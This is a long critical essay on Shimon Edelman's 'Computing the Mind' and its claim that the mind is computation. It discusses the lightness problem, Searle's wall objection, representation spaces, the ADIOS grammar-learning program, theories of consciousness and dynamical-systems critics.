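# Shimon Edelman's "Computing the Mind" and the claim that the mind is computation

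## What does Edelman mean by saying that the mind is computation?

*Computing the Mind: How the Mind Really Works* (Oxford University Press, 2008) is a long survey of cognitive science by Shimon Edelman, a psychologist and computer scientist at Cornell University. Edelman defends a strong version of the computational theory of mind, the view that mental states and processes are computations. He applies it to perception, memory, language, thought and consciousness, and concludes that a mind could run on something other than a brain.

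According to his curriculum vitae, Shimon Edelman earned a doctorate in computer science from the Weizmann Institute in Israel in 1988, has written many papers on how people and machines recognize objects by sight, and has been a professor at Cornell since 1999. He is not the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, who doubted that computation could explain the mind.

The contents pages of *Computing the Mind*, which Edelman dated August 2007, list three parts. "Foundations" introduces minds, computation and brains. "Faculties" has one chapter each on perception, memory, language and thinking, and "Finale" covers consciousness, free will and ethics. William Rapaport quotes the book's main claims, with page numbers, in his 2011 notes for the University at Buffalo's *Introduction to Cognitive Science*. The bluntest is "A mind is an instance of computation" (p. 499). *On the Nature of Minds*, a journal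 article (Edelman, 2008), condenses the argument for that claim into a few pages, starting from two everyday tasks.

### Seeing grey and jumping onto a table

The light that a sheet of card sends to the eye depends on how strongly a lamp lights it and on what share of that light the card reflects:

measured light = illumination × reflectance

The eye receives only the product of illumination and reflectance. A reading of 40, in arbitrary units, could come from an illumination of 80 on a card that reflects 0.5 of the light, or from an illumination of 50 on a card that reflects 0.8 of it. A grey card in strong light and a paler one in weak light can therefore give the same reading on a light meter, yet people can usually tell them apart. Vision scientists call the question of how they do this the lightness problem. Edelman describes the task as factoring a number, because the brain has to recover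 both quantities from their product.

One equation cannot determine two unknowns, so the brain needs a further assumption about the world. It might assume, for instance, that the lamp lights the whole scene evenly and that the brightest patch in view is white. If that patch gives a reading of 72 and white surfaces reflect 0.9 of the light, the illumination is 72 / 0.9 = 80, and the card that gave a reading of 40 has a reflectance of 40 / 80 = 0.5. The same assumption predicts that people will mistake a dark card for a white one when it is the only thing the beam hits, and they do (psychologists call this the Gelb effect).

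In Edelman's second task, a cat jumping onto a table must push off from the floor with enough momentum to clear the edge, but not so much that it overshoots and hits the wall. To rise 0.8 metres, a 4-kilogram cat must leave the floor at about 4 metres per second, and the momentum it needs also depends on how far away the table is. Edelman takes the safe landing as evidence that the cat's brain "successfully carried out a series of arithmetic operations" on quantities that represent gravity, the cat's mass and the layout of the room. He adds that the brain need not represent them explicitly.

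The cat may have nothing like a number for gravity in its head. Practice could have tuned its muscles so that seeing a table at a certain distance triggers a push of a certain strength. Edelman would count this as computation too, because it still takes the cat from what it sees to what it has to do. His argument therefore depends heavily on what he means by "computation".

### The definition

In the article, Edelman defines a computation as "a process that establishes a mapping among some symbolic domains". A mapping pairs items of one kind with items of another, as addition pairs 3 and 2 with 5. The symbols need not be numbers. His other examples are finding that two sets of letters have a member in common, grouping the concepts of cat, raccoon and deer, and an oscillator settling into a repeating cycle. He counts the oscillator as equally computational, though it changes continuously rather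 than in steps. A physical system carries out a computation if another process can interpret its changes of state as the right kind of mapping.

To show how two unlike things can compute the same function, he sets an electrical circuit beside a brick that hangs from a spring. The circuit has a coil of inductance *L* and a capacitor of capacitance *C*, which holds a charge *q*. The brick has mass *m* and displacement *x*, and the spring has stiffness *k*. Ignoring friction and electrical resistance, they obey these equations:

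circuit: −*L* d²*q*/d*t*² = *q*/*C*

brick: *m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*

In both, the further the quantity strays from zero, the harder the system drives it back. If each starts from rest at its largest value, *q*₀ or *x*₀, the solutions are:

*q* = *q*₀ cos(*ωt*), with *ω* = √(1/*LC*)

*x* = *x*₀ cos(*ωt*), with *ω* = √(*k*/*m*)

A 1-kilogram brick on a spring with a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre oscillates with *ω* = 2 per second, as does a circuit with a 1-henry coil and a 0.25-farad capacitor. Once we choose how much charge represents a centimetre, we can work out the brick's position from the charge on the capacitor, or vice versa.

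Different materials can carry out the same computation, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Edelman's examples are silicon chips, neural tissue, clockwork and networks of chemical reactions. If cognition is computation, any of them could in principle carry out the same cognitive act. Edelman also argues, on page 6 of the book as quoted in the University at Buffalo notes, that anyone who grants friends and neighbours the same mental capacities as their own "must recognize the mind as an organizational entity", because no two people share a brain. This is a good argument that the particular atoms do not matter. It is a weaker argument that neurons do not matter, because all of these people have neurons.

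Edelman pairs multiple realizability with a 1977 proposal by the vision researchers David Marr and Tomaso Poggio that a full account of the brain needs several levels of analysis. One level concerns the problem a system solves, such as splitting the light reading into its two factors. Another concerns the procedure, such as scaling every reading against the brightest patch. The lowest concerns the hardware that runs the procedure. Several procedures can usually solve the same problem, and each procedure can run on several kinds of hardware.

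Edelman thinks the problem level is usually the key to an explanation, and he complains that cognitive scientists tend to leave it out. He is scathing about colleagues who treat connectionism, the modelling of the mind with networks of simple neuron-like units, as a theory in itself. He compares them to an aeronautical engineer who professes "fixedwingism", when the flow of air around the wing's profile explains lift in both aeroplanes and helicopters.

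The scheme creates a problem for his own argument, though. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) illustrates it with the task of sorting a list. Many different procedures will sort the list, and brains, computers, water pipes or a crowd of people could carry out any of them. Behaviour that fits the task therefore does not reveal the procedure behind it. By the same reasoning, the cat's safe landing shows that its brain solved the problem, but not whether it did so by anything resembling arithmetic.

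### From describing a task to saying what a mind is

Edelman concludes from examples like these that, however else one may describe cognition, "computation is what it actually is". But the examples show only that one can describe what a brain achieves as a computation, and he acknowledges that his definition lets one describe almost anything that way. A stone rolling down a hillside computes its position and velocity in exactly the sense in which his laptop computes the position of the cursor. The universe as a whole also computes, although nothing outside it can use the result. If the claim about minds meant only that they compute in this sense, it would be true but would tell us very little.

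The philosopher David Chalmers explains more clearly what the claim needs to be by comparing cognition with digestion in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993). Like any physical process, digestion carries out some computation. But a desktop computer could carry out the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation cannot be what makes the process digestion. By contrast, computationalists hold that a system thinks *because* it carries out a certain computation, and that anything else that carried out the same computation would think too.

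Edelman more or less gives reasons for this stronger claim in the case of lightness. The task produces an estimate, and a camera chip that reaches the same estimate in the same way has done the same job. It is hard to say what would be missing. The cat is a mixed case, since a computer could work out the momentum but would not end up on the table. The claim is much harder to defend for felt experience, which neither example addresses.

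Edelman uses evolution to explain what separates the brain from the stone. Living things are under constant pressure to represent whatever in their surroundings affects their survival. Some of them evolved brains, which are organs that specialize in tracking the environment in order to anticipate it. A cat about to jump has something in its head that represents the table. The stone's path depends on the slope, but nothing in the stone represents the part of the hill ahead of it.

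This is a sensible answer, but it adds representation to the theory. Minds are now distinguished by representing things in order to predict, and computation is how they do it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, some philosophers treat the two claims as separate, and one can hold that the mind computes without holding that it represents, but Edelman needs both. His answer also gives no sharp boundary, though he may be content with that, because plants and bacteria also track their surroundings to some degree.

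### Searle's wall

The philosopher John Searle objected to definitions this broad in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He argued that, under such a definition, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program of the time, because the wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs, so it would be uninformative to call the brain a computer. Searle contrasts computers, which can consist of anything to which someone can assign 0s and 1s, with carburettors, which must be made of something that can produce a particular physical effect.

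Edelman answers with an argument from Chalmers. One might match the state of his brain at a single instant to the state of some of the oxygen molecules in the room. A moment later, the brain and the molecules will have changed in different ways, and the match will almost certainly fail. A system runs a computation only if its states match those of the computation through the whole series of changes.

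As stated, the reply is too weak. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already found a way to make a match last, which Chalmers (1996) explains in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is never in exactly the same state twice, so we can name its states in the seven successive minutes *s*₁ to *s*₇. If we label *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ and *s*₇ "A" and the others "B", the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA, just as a machine that alternates between two states would. The match holds through every change because we chose the labels afterwards to make it hold.

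Chalmers therefore requires more than Edelman's summary mentions: the match must also cover changes that would have happened if the object had been in a different state. If the program includes a rule that state C leads to state D, then the rock must reliably go into D if something puts it into C. Chalmers shows that even this is not quite enough for very simple programs, so he also requires the separate parts of a computation to correspond to separate parts of the object. Almost no object meets these requirements for a given complex computation. A computation with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states, and each of them sets a condition on what must come next. Chalmers puts the odds that an arbitrary set of physical states would meet all the conditions at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

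Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, still objects to the appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances. He argues that, over a limited period, any open physical system goes through the states of a given program run. Oron Shagrir argues that one system could implement several complex automata at once. If the right computation is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds. Chalmers acknowledges some loose ends, including a kind of false implementation that his conditions fail to exclude, though it would very quickly become larger than the known universe. These objections don't make the WordStar wall a practical worry again, and Searle accepts that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule it out.

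Searle's deeper objection is that someone has to assign computation to a thing, because it is not a physical feature as mass is. Edelman agrees that computation always depends on one system interpreting another, though he holds that interpretation determines only which computation a process carries out, not whether it carries one out. Chalmers disagrees. He thinks an observer may choose among several true descriptions of a system, but whether each is true is an objective matter. Edelman uses Chalmers's reply but gives up this objectivity, which was part of what made the reply strong.

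Edelman can respond to this problem by putting the interpreter inside the head. One part of the brain processes the output of another, much as a scientist studies a brain, and this happens whether or not anyone is watching. This would be a promising response if it were clear what "interpreting" means here.

One group of neurons responds to another, but a brick also responds to its spring. To explain why only the neurons interpret anything, Edelman has to appeal again to evolution and to what the responses are for.

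### "No viable alternatives"

Edelman writes in the article that the computational framework "has no viable alternatives". Under his definition of computation it could hardly have any, because every scientific account of the mind describes a physical system that changes state in a lawful way, and every such system computes. Any rival theory would therefore count as computational too. Searle makes a similar complaint about the literature he attacks. He believes neither that the brain is a computer nor that people have immortal souls, but he says writers often assume that anyone who denies the first claim must accept the second.

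If the claim is instead that minds are minds because of the computations they carry out, people still defend alternatives to it. *Reincarnating the Identity Theory* (2018) revives the view that mental states are brain states, and calls for testing multiple realizability case by case instead of deducing it from the nature of information. *Cognition Without Neural Representation* (2022) drops the internal representations that Edelman relies on. These views may be wrong, but Edelman's two examples do not rule them out.

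Edelman's remark is easier to defend if it is about how to do research. The computational account of lightness identifies what information the eye lacks and what assumption would make up for it, and it predicts when people will see the wrong shade. A theory that leaves out what problem vision solves has no obvious way to do the same. But an identity theorist could accept the whole calculation and still hold that seeing grey is something neurons do, and that a chip with the same output would not be seeing grey.

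## How does the book explain perception, language and consciousness as computation?

In the chapters on the mental faculties, Edelman tries to support the claim that a mind is an instance of computation. He thinks a few elementary operations recur throughout: acquiring patterns, comparing them and generalizing from them. He writes that a system that can do this in any domain, while keeping control of what it is doing, is well equipped for perception, memory, language and analogy (pp. 372–373, quoted in the University at Buffalo notes). Memory, for example, loses the details of an event but keeps the gist, which is usually a good statistical summary (p. 214).

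### Perception as a matter of distance

Suppose an eye measures only a fruit's length and yellowness. A banana that is 18 centimetres long and scores 0.9 for yellowness is then a point on a graph, 18 along and 0.9 up. Weight would add a third dimension, and a thousand measurements would need a thousand dimensions. However many there are, the distance between two fruits is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their measurements. Edelman calls a space like this a representation space. In a brain, the measurements are the activities of neurons, so the space has one dimension per neuron.

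After the eye has seen many bananas, the points form a cloud, and its shape holds information that no single point does. If longer bananas tend to be heavier, the cloud stretches along a diagonal, and a system that has learned its shape can guess a banana's weight from its length. Edelman writes that such clouds are the only things connected to the outside world that a cognitive system can ever know (p. 92). He also insists that the space is more than a metaphor: "It's there for real" (p. 93). This is fair, since the neurons do have those levels of activity. But a stone also has many measurable properties, so it has a space too. The interesting question is whether distances in the neurons' space explain what people and animals do.

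The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that they do. According to his universal law of generalization, the likelihood that someone will extend what they know about one thing to another falls off exponentially with the distance *d* between them:

likelihood of generalizing = *e*^(−*d*)

In suitable units, the likelihood is 1 at distance 0, 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 3. Each additional unit of distance multiplies it by about 0.37.

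Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, summarize where the law comes from. Someone bites into an apple and finds it crunchy. They assume that the apple lies in a region of the space where things are crunchy, but they don't know the region's location, size or shape. On a single dimension, if a region of length *s* is equally likely to lie anywhere that includes the first apple, it also includes a second apple at distance *d* with probability 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is greater than *s*. A region of length 4 includes an apple at distance 1 with probability 0.75 and one at distance 2 with probability 0.5. For a region of length 2, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0. The person has to average over all possible lengths, and if the probability density of a length *s* is *s* × *e*^(−*s*), the average is exactly *e*^(−*d*). Shepard found that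 other assumptions about the regions typically lead to much the same curve.

Testing the law requires a way to measure psychological distance. Shepard's method, multidimensional scaling, starts from people's judgments of how similar things are, or from how often they confuse them, and arranges the things as points so that similar ones lie close together. The method is partly circular, because it assumes that similarity declines with distance and so cannot also show that it does. But it does not assume that the decline is exponential, which is the shape Shepard found for colours, speech sounds and Morse code signals. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, call his case impressive, but they note that researchers disagree about whether there is an internal space at all, even for pure tones.

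Most early tests used small sets of artificial stimuli. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, used 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They took 214,200 existing similarity judgments and collected 390,819 answers to questions such as how likely it is that the second animal has a certain enzyme if the first one does. The results supported the law, but the two kinds of judgment agreed much better for animals (a correlation of 0.71) than for vegetables (0.36). Some of that gap may be noise, but it could also mean that people use somewhat different distances for different questions, in which case a single representation space for vegetables is a simplification.

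### In what sense perception is truthful

Edelman argues that perception can be truthful about the relations among things, even though the brain activity involved in seeing a banana does not look like a banana. In the book, perception is truthful for sorting things into categories to the extent that the layout of the internal space reflects their natural similarities (p. 123). *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots* (Edelman, 2014) gives the example of two shades of yellow that look more like each other than like a shade of green. This perception can be accurate without anything in the head being yellow.

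Edelman was replying to Donald Hoffman and colleagues, who had argued that natural selection shapes perception to favor fitness rather than truth. He thinks that representing relations between things truthfully is useful and easy to achieve. It requires only a smooth mapping from the world to the representation space, in which small changes in the thing cause small changes in the response. Suppose three bananas have greenness 1, 2 and 5, and a cell responds with the square of the greenness, giving 1, 4 and 25. The cell exaggerates the gaps, but the first two bananas are still the closest pair.

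Edelman acknowledges that this works only for things that are already fairly similar. Red and violet light lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet they look more like each other than either looks like green.

Smoothness also guarantees less than Edelman suggests when there are several measurements. An eye that magnified differences in colour a hundredfold relative to differences in length would still respond smoothly, but a slightly greener banana would look more different to it than one twice as long. We can call this eye wrong only if we know how much each difference should count. Edelman accepts that an animal's needs, shaped by evolution, partly determine the distances. So perception can get similarities right, but only in the respects that matter to the perceiver, and accepting this means conceding a good deal to Hoffman.

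Representation spaces suit the argument that the mind is computation because, like the solution to the lightness problem, they do not depend on neurons. If a computer with a camera gave each fruit the same position in such a space as a person does, it would sort fruit the same way and make the same mistakes.

### Learning a language by lining up sentences

Edelman thinks that language runs on the same principles as the rest of cognition. A sentence is a sequence, so the learner cannot simply measure how far it is from another one, but can line the two up and see where they match. Take three sentences:

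the cat sat

the dog sat

the cat ran

The first two sentences match except in the middle, so *cat* and *dog* can fill the same slot. The learner groups them and treats "the {cat, dog}" as a single unit, a step Edelman calls unitization. Likewise, the first and third sentences show that *sat* and *ran* are interchangeable. The learner can now produce "the dog ran", which it has never heard. It can then use the new units in further comparisons, building small patterns into larger ones.

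The learner may generalize too far. If it also hears "the rain stopped" and "the cat stopped", it might group *rain* with *cat* and produce "the rain sat". It needs a way to tell which matches are reliable.

Parents seem to make this easier. *On look-ahead in language* (Edelman, 2009) describes "variation sets", runs of sentences that partly repeat one another, such as "look at the kitty", "look at the nice kitty" and "look at the fluffy kitty". In eight collections of English speech to children, over 20% of what caregivers said belonged to runs whose sentences shared at least two words. The child can therefore compare sentences heard seconds apart, without searching through months of memories. The parent's tone of voice and gaze also help the child tell which word refers to the cat.

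Edelman had already helped turn learning by alignment into a program, ADIOS, with Zach Solan, David Horn and Eytan Ruppin of Tel Aviv University. *Unsupervised learning of natural languages* (Solan, Horn and colleagues, 2005) describes how the program stores each sentence as a path through a network of words and looks for stretches that many paths share. Edelman's example in The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) was "saw a film today", which might appear in sentences that begin and end differently. If nine out of ten paths through "saw a film" continue to "today", but only three of those nine then agree on the next word, the share drops from 0.9 to 0.33. The program takes a sharp drop as a sign that the pattern has ended, and it finds the beginning in the same way by working backwards. If the drops pass a statistical test, the program makes the whole stretch a new unit.

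ADIOS then looks for words that can replace one another within a pattern. In one run it learned that *bird*, *cat*, *cow*, *dog*, *horse* and *rabbit* could all follow *the*. It treats these words as interchangeable only in the context where it found them, which helps prevent sentences like "the rain sat".

ADIOS did almost perfectly on an artificial language with seven rules. A harder test used ATIS-2, a collection of English sentences from people asking about air travel. After training on 12,700 sentences, ADIOS could account for 40% of 343 new ones. Human judges accepted about 70% of the sentences it generated, roughly the same as for real sentences. A grammar that experts had written by hand covered slightly more of the new sentences (45%), but almost everything it generated was ungrammatical. ADIOS also predicted the next word fairly well, with uncertainty equivalent to choosing among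 11.5 equally likely words, compared with about 14 for the best models based on three-word sequences.

These were good results for 2005, though Solan and colleagues called the program "clearly incomplete" as a model of how children learn, because it had no concepts and no contact with the world that people talk about. Neural language models have since gone much further. Wilcox et al. (2025) report that models can learn robust linguistic generalizations from 100 million words or fewer, though not yet by cognitively plausible mechanisms. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that such models learn even hard constructions. Edelman quotes an estimate that an average ten-year-old has heard just under 250 million words.

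### The Underground and the quarrel with Chomsky

Edelman illustrates his picture of language with a map of the London Underground, which the book includes. The stations are the words and patterns that a speaker knows, every possible trip is a grammatical utterance, and the city above ground is meaning. In our toy corpus, the line from *the* branches to *cat* and *dog*, and each connects to both *sat* and *ran*. Learning a language means building this network. The map also has to show how heavy the traffic is, because speakers know which routes people usually take as well as which ones exist.

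The linguist Noam Chomsky held that knowing a language means having a grammar, a formal system of rules that separates well-formed sentences from the rest, and that children can acquire one because much of it is innate. Edelman instead thinks that knowing a language means, roughly, being able to make sense of what you hear and to reply or act appropriately. He also says that calling grammar innate avoids the question of how anyone could learn it.

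Part of the dispute is about statistics. Chomsky argued that grammar has nothing to do with probability, because nobody had ever said "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously," yet it is plainly better English than the same words jumbled. Edelman points out that a simple statistical model later rated the sentence 200,000 times more probable than a scrambled version.

They also disagree about the limits of grammar. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" follows the rules of English, but hardly anyone understands it at first hearing. A Chomskyan would say that the grammar allows the sentence but that it overloads memory. Edelman thinks it simpler to say that the grammar itself is probabilistic and so has limits built in (p. 270). I find this less convincing than his point about the green ideas, because people can work out what the sentence means given time and a pencil. They seem to know more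 English than they can use in real time.

The best argument on Chomsky's side concerns what children could learn from the sentences they hear. English speakers turn "the man is happy" into a question by moving *is* to the front. With "the man who is tall is happy", they move the second *is* to get "is the man who is tall happy?" Moving the first would give "is the man who tall is happy?" The simple example fits two rules: move the first *is*, or move the *is* of the main clause. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) recounts Chomsky's argument that someone could go through much or all of life without hearing a sentence that shows which rule is right. If speakers still get it right, they must be relying on something they didn't learn from the sentences they heard.

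Edelman's method offers a possible answer. If the learner has already made "the man who is tall" into a unit that can replace "the man", it can put that unit into "is the man happy?" and get the right question without considering the wrong rule. But the ADIOS program ties its groups to the contexts where it found them, so a swap that works before "is happy" may not be available after an initial *is*. If the program relaxes that restriction, it may again produce "the rain sat".

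Solan and colleagues agree that every learner needs some bias, and their algorithm, ADIOS, is biased towards patterns inside patterns. The disagreement is therefore about whether the bias that children need is specific to language. ADIOS supports Edelman's view because it has no built-in knowledge of nouns or verbs, and it could also classify enzymes from their protein sequences about as well as a system that used the physical properties of their amino acids. The success of recent language models also weakens the claim that text is too poor a source to learn language from. But these models learn in a way no child does, so they don't show how children learn language.

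Edelman later wrote, in the abstract of *Verbal behavior without syntactic structures* (Edelman, 2019), that nobody has produced even an approximate generative grammar for any language and that the idea of an innate universal grammar "has proved barren". He also wrote that attempts to show how experience could teach such a grammar "invariably come up short", which seems to include ADIOS. However, *Language and other complex behaviors* (Edelman, 2017) still treats language as a form of navigation, as in the Underground example.

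### Access and the self

In the chapter on consciousness, "Being No One", Edelman's unifying idea is that representations have access to one another and to the outside world, which serves as a kind of external memory (p. 395). For example, if your visual system has estimated the shade of a card but only the muscles of your hand can use the estimate, you might pick up the right card without being able to say why. Once the systems for memory, planning and speech can use the estimate too, you can compare the card with yesterday's, decide to buy it and tell someone that it is grey.

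This is a good account of access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action, and it is clearly computational. Edelman wants it to cover phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, as well. He calls access to information "the core computational issue" in attention, phenomenal awareness and reflection on oneself (p. 431). It is not clear why access should be the core issue in felt experience. We can describe how information passes from one system to another in as much detail as we like without mentioning felt experience, and Edelman later decided that access was not enough.

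Edelman borrows four steps from Metzinger to explain the self. He says they quickly dispose of the "hard problem", the question of why physical processes give rise to experience at all (pp. 418–419).

1. The reality that we experience is virtual. You never experience the card itself, only what your brain makes of the signals from your eyes.

2. This virtual reality is a simulation of the world. It is usually accurate enough to act on, but it can go wrong. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber one at the same time, and after a minute or two the rubber hand feels like the person's own. Realpe-Gómez (2018), in *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within*, cites this as an experiment that Metzinger considers consistent with his theory.

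3. The system does not recognize the simulation as a simulation. Metzinger calls this transparency: "We do not see the window but only the bird flying by."

4. The part of the simulation that represents the system itself is special. Metzinger calls it the self-model. Because it sits inside the model of the world, it gives that model a centre, which we experience as ourselves.

Edelman concludes that the "I" is a kind of computation and could therefore run on different materials. This account of the self is attractive because it explains why people feel that they look out at the world from somewhere behind their eyes, although nobody has found an observer inside the head. It also explains why the feeling is so hard to get rid of, since the brain cannot detect that the observer is part of its model.

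This account may not explain feeling, however. A robot vacuum cleaner can build a map of a flat from its sensors and deal with the flat only through that map, which it uses to plan its routes. It cannot represent the fact that the map is a map, and the marker for its own position is special because every route starts there. This is a crude version of all four steps, but we have no reason to think the robot experiences anything. One could reply that its model is far too simple and that a much richer one might produce experience. But then experience would depend on the model's richness, and the four steps do not explain how.

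The wording of the steps points to the same gap. The first two are about "the experienced reality", so they presuppose experience. Metzinger's definition of transparency likewise begins with "a conscious world-model". The steps may well explain why a conscious system would take itself to be a self in direct contact with the world. They may even explain why a system without feelings would insist that it was one, but they don't explain why any system has experiences at all.

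Edelman could answer that seeming to have an experience is the same as having one, so if your foot seems to hurt, it hurts. But "seems" can mean either that you feel pain or only that your brain represents damage to the foot and makes you say "ouch". The answer works only if "seems" means that you feel pain, and the computational account explains only the representation and the behavior.

Representation spaces explain experience a little better. In his 2014 paper, Edelman describes phenomenal awareness as primarily an awareness of differences. If so, part of looking orange is looking closer to red than to blue, and distances between points in a space can represent that. This could explain a lot about how experiences relate to one another. But a table of distances between paint samples would contain the same relations, and the table presumably has no experience of orange.

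In a later exchange, Edelman argued outright that feelings are computations, though not the kind carried out by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad replied in *Internal/External Isomorphism, Discrimination and Feeling* that Edelman defines computation so broadly that the claim means only that feelings are somehow properties of physical processes. The claim does not explain which physical processes feel like something or why.

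## How was the book received, and how does Edelman answer critics who start from dynamics or the body?

The scientists who endorsed *Computing the Mind* were kinder than Harnad. The book's jacket, which Edelman designed himself, carries six recommendations. The physiologist Horace Barlow wrote that he was promised a map of the London Underground on page 1, found out why on page 275, and was trapped by the pages in between. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou liked that the book didn't favour any one discipline, and Robert Goldstone, another psychologist, called it "awe-inspiring". Aaron Sloman, who works on artificial intelligence, thinks everyone who studies the mind should have to build working cognitive systems, and he said reading this book "comes pretty close" to doing that. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, highlighted the most important point for the argument, that computation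 here "boils down not to computers, but to organization".

Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so the endorsements are unlikely to include criticism. The sixth endorser, Tomaso Poggio, was not neutral either, since the book adopts the levels of analysis that he and Marr proposed.

The readily available record of the book's reception consists of endorsements, teaching use and citations rather than independent reviews. In his course notes at the University at Buffalo, for example, William Rapaport arranges quotations from the book under eleven headings, mostly without comment. He also refers students to Jerry Fodor's *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, an attack on another popular computational account of the mind.

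Edelman's article *On the Nature of Minds* drew a more direct response. It appeared in a special issue on whether cognitive science needs one theoretical framework or several. dblp's *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence, Volume 20* lists three main articles, four commentaries and a reply from each set of authors. One of the commentators, Guy Van Orden, belonged to a school that denies that the mind is computation.

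### The case for dynamics

Members of this school think of cognition as continuous change in a brain, a body and a world that all affect one another. They see no need for internal symbols. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder, who edited the collection *Mind as Motion* (1995) with the linguist Robert Port, argued for this view using the example of a steam engine.

The engine has to run at a steady speed although its load keeps changing. An engineer could build a device that measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates a correction and then adjusts the steam valve. James Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle from which two weighted arms hang. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage narrows the valve. When it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. At a steady speed, the angle *θ* between each arm and the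 spindle satisfies

cos *θ* = *g* / (*l*Ω²)

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, *l* is the length of the arm and Ω is the speed of the spindle. A 20-centimetre arm hangs at about 40 degrees when the spindle turns at 8 radians per second, and at about 61 degrees when it turns at 10. Since the arms affect the engine while the engine affects the arms, van Gelder thought that linked equations describe them better than a list of instructions does. He suggested that cognition might be more like the governor than like a computer.

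Esther Thelen and Linda Smith applied the approach to infants. In a task that Jean Piaget devised, an adult repeatedly hides a toy at place A, and the baby reaches for it each time. When the adult then hides it at B while the baby watches, many babies still reach for A. Piaget thought that they lacked a mature concept of an object. Thelen and Smith explained the mistake by where the baby is looking, what its arm has just been doing and how it is sitting. Smith, Thelen and colleagues later found that babies often reached correctly if someone stood them up before hiding the toy at B. This is hard to explain on Piaget's view, because standing up probably doesn't improve a baby's concept of an object.

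Van Orden studied adults. In 2003 he, John Holden and Michael Turvey argued that the small variations in people's response times over a long series of trials are correlated. They form a pattern called 1/*f* noise, in which slow drifts are larger than quick fluctuations. The three took this as a sign that performance emerges from interactions throughout the system rather than from separate components that each add their own delay.

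### Edelman's answer is "yes"

Edelman begins his article by asking whether minds are dynamical or symbolic, and answers that they are both. He reasons that brains are dynamical systems because they obey the laws of physics, and that minds are symbolic because they are bundles of computations. His book had already described the brain as a dynamical system that produces the mind by "implementing all manner of computations" (p. 79).

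By Edelman's definition, Watt's governor computes too, because we can interpret the angle of its arms as the engine's speed and the position of its valve as a correction. This reply is a little too easy, because van Gelder was denying that the governor works by manipulating symbols that stand for things, and Edelman's definition doesn't require it to. To that extent, they disagree only about what the word "computation" means.

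Edelman's appeal to levels of analysis has more substance. The equation for the governor gives the angle of the arms but not the device's purpose, which is to keep the engine steady. Someone who knew only the equation would not know why an electronic controller could replace the governor. Edelman thinks dynamicists often stop at this sort of description, and his example is the work of Van Orden, Holden and Turvey, whose laws he calls "descriptive rather than explanatory". This is a fair criticism of the research on response times. We can learn little from the pattern in the noise about how anyone recognizes a word, and several ordinary processes running at different speeds can together produce much the same pattern.

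The criticism is less fair to Thelen and Smith, whom Edelman puts on the same list. Their view of what the baby was doing led them to change something that Piaget's theory gave no reason to change.

Edelman is equally critical of Fodor, who held that people think in an inner language. He thinks Fodor was also wrong to want a single kind of explanation. In Edelman's view, both descriptions are legitimate, and scientists should choose whichever explains more. But he also argues that some parts of a brain need to behave as if they had symbols, whichever description scientists prefer.

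### Turning a continuous system into symbols

Symbolic dynamics describes a continuous system as a sequence of discrete symbols. For example, a system's state might be a number between 0 and 1. Every second the number doubles, and if the result is 1 or more, the system subtracts 1. Starting from 0.1, it goes to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, back to 0.2 and so on. If we write L whenever the number is below 0.5 and R otherwise, we get LLLRRL and so on.

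The string can carry a lot of information about the system. If it begins with L, the system started below 0.5; if it begins with LL, below 0.25; and if it begins with LLL, below 0.125. But how much information the string carries depends on how we divide the range. Suppose we write A for numbers from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.5 to 0.75, and B for the rest. Then 0.1 and 0.6 both get an A, and since both go to 0.2 next, their strings will be the same. Edelman acknowledges that a bad division can even lead to inconsistent interpretations. He therefore needs a reason to think that the brain has divisions of its own.

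His reason is that one part of a brain can use another part's output only if it can interpret that output reliably. Edelman argues that discrete states help with this in three ways.

Discrete symbols make it simpler to match one person's mental states to another's. Two people's brains differ, so no state of mine is identical to any state of yours. We can still understand each other if the relations among my states match the relations among yours, so that *cat* is closer to *dog* than to *table* for both of us. With ten distinct states each, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them up, and the relations rule out most of these. With continuous states, there are infinitely many ways. Discrete symbols also let people say new things by making longer strings. Forty speech sounds give 64,000 strings of three and over 100 million strings of five, though a real language uses only a small fraction of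 them.

The point about longer strings is sound, but the one about matching is weaker. Two maps of a town at different scales contain infinitely many points, yet three landmarks are normally enough to line them up, because places that are close together on one map are close together on the other. Edelman relied on this kind of smoothness in his account of perception. He calls discrete states the most straightforward way to make the matching manageable, which allows for other ways.

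Resistance to noise is a better argument. Suppose a signal starts at 1 and loses 0.1 each time one group of neurons passes it to the next. After six steps it is down to 0.4, and a receiver that reads every signal as 0 or 1 will read it as 0. If each group restores the signal to the nearest whole number before passing it on, it will still be 1 after any number of steps. Edelman's biological example is the genetic code, which has to pass intact from one generation to the next.

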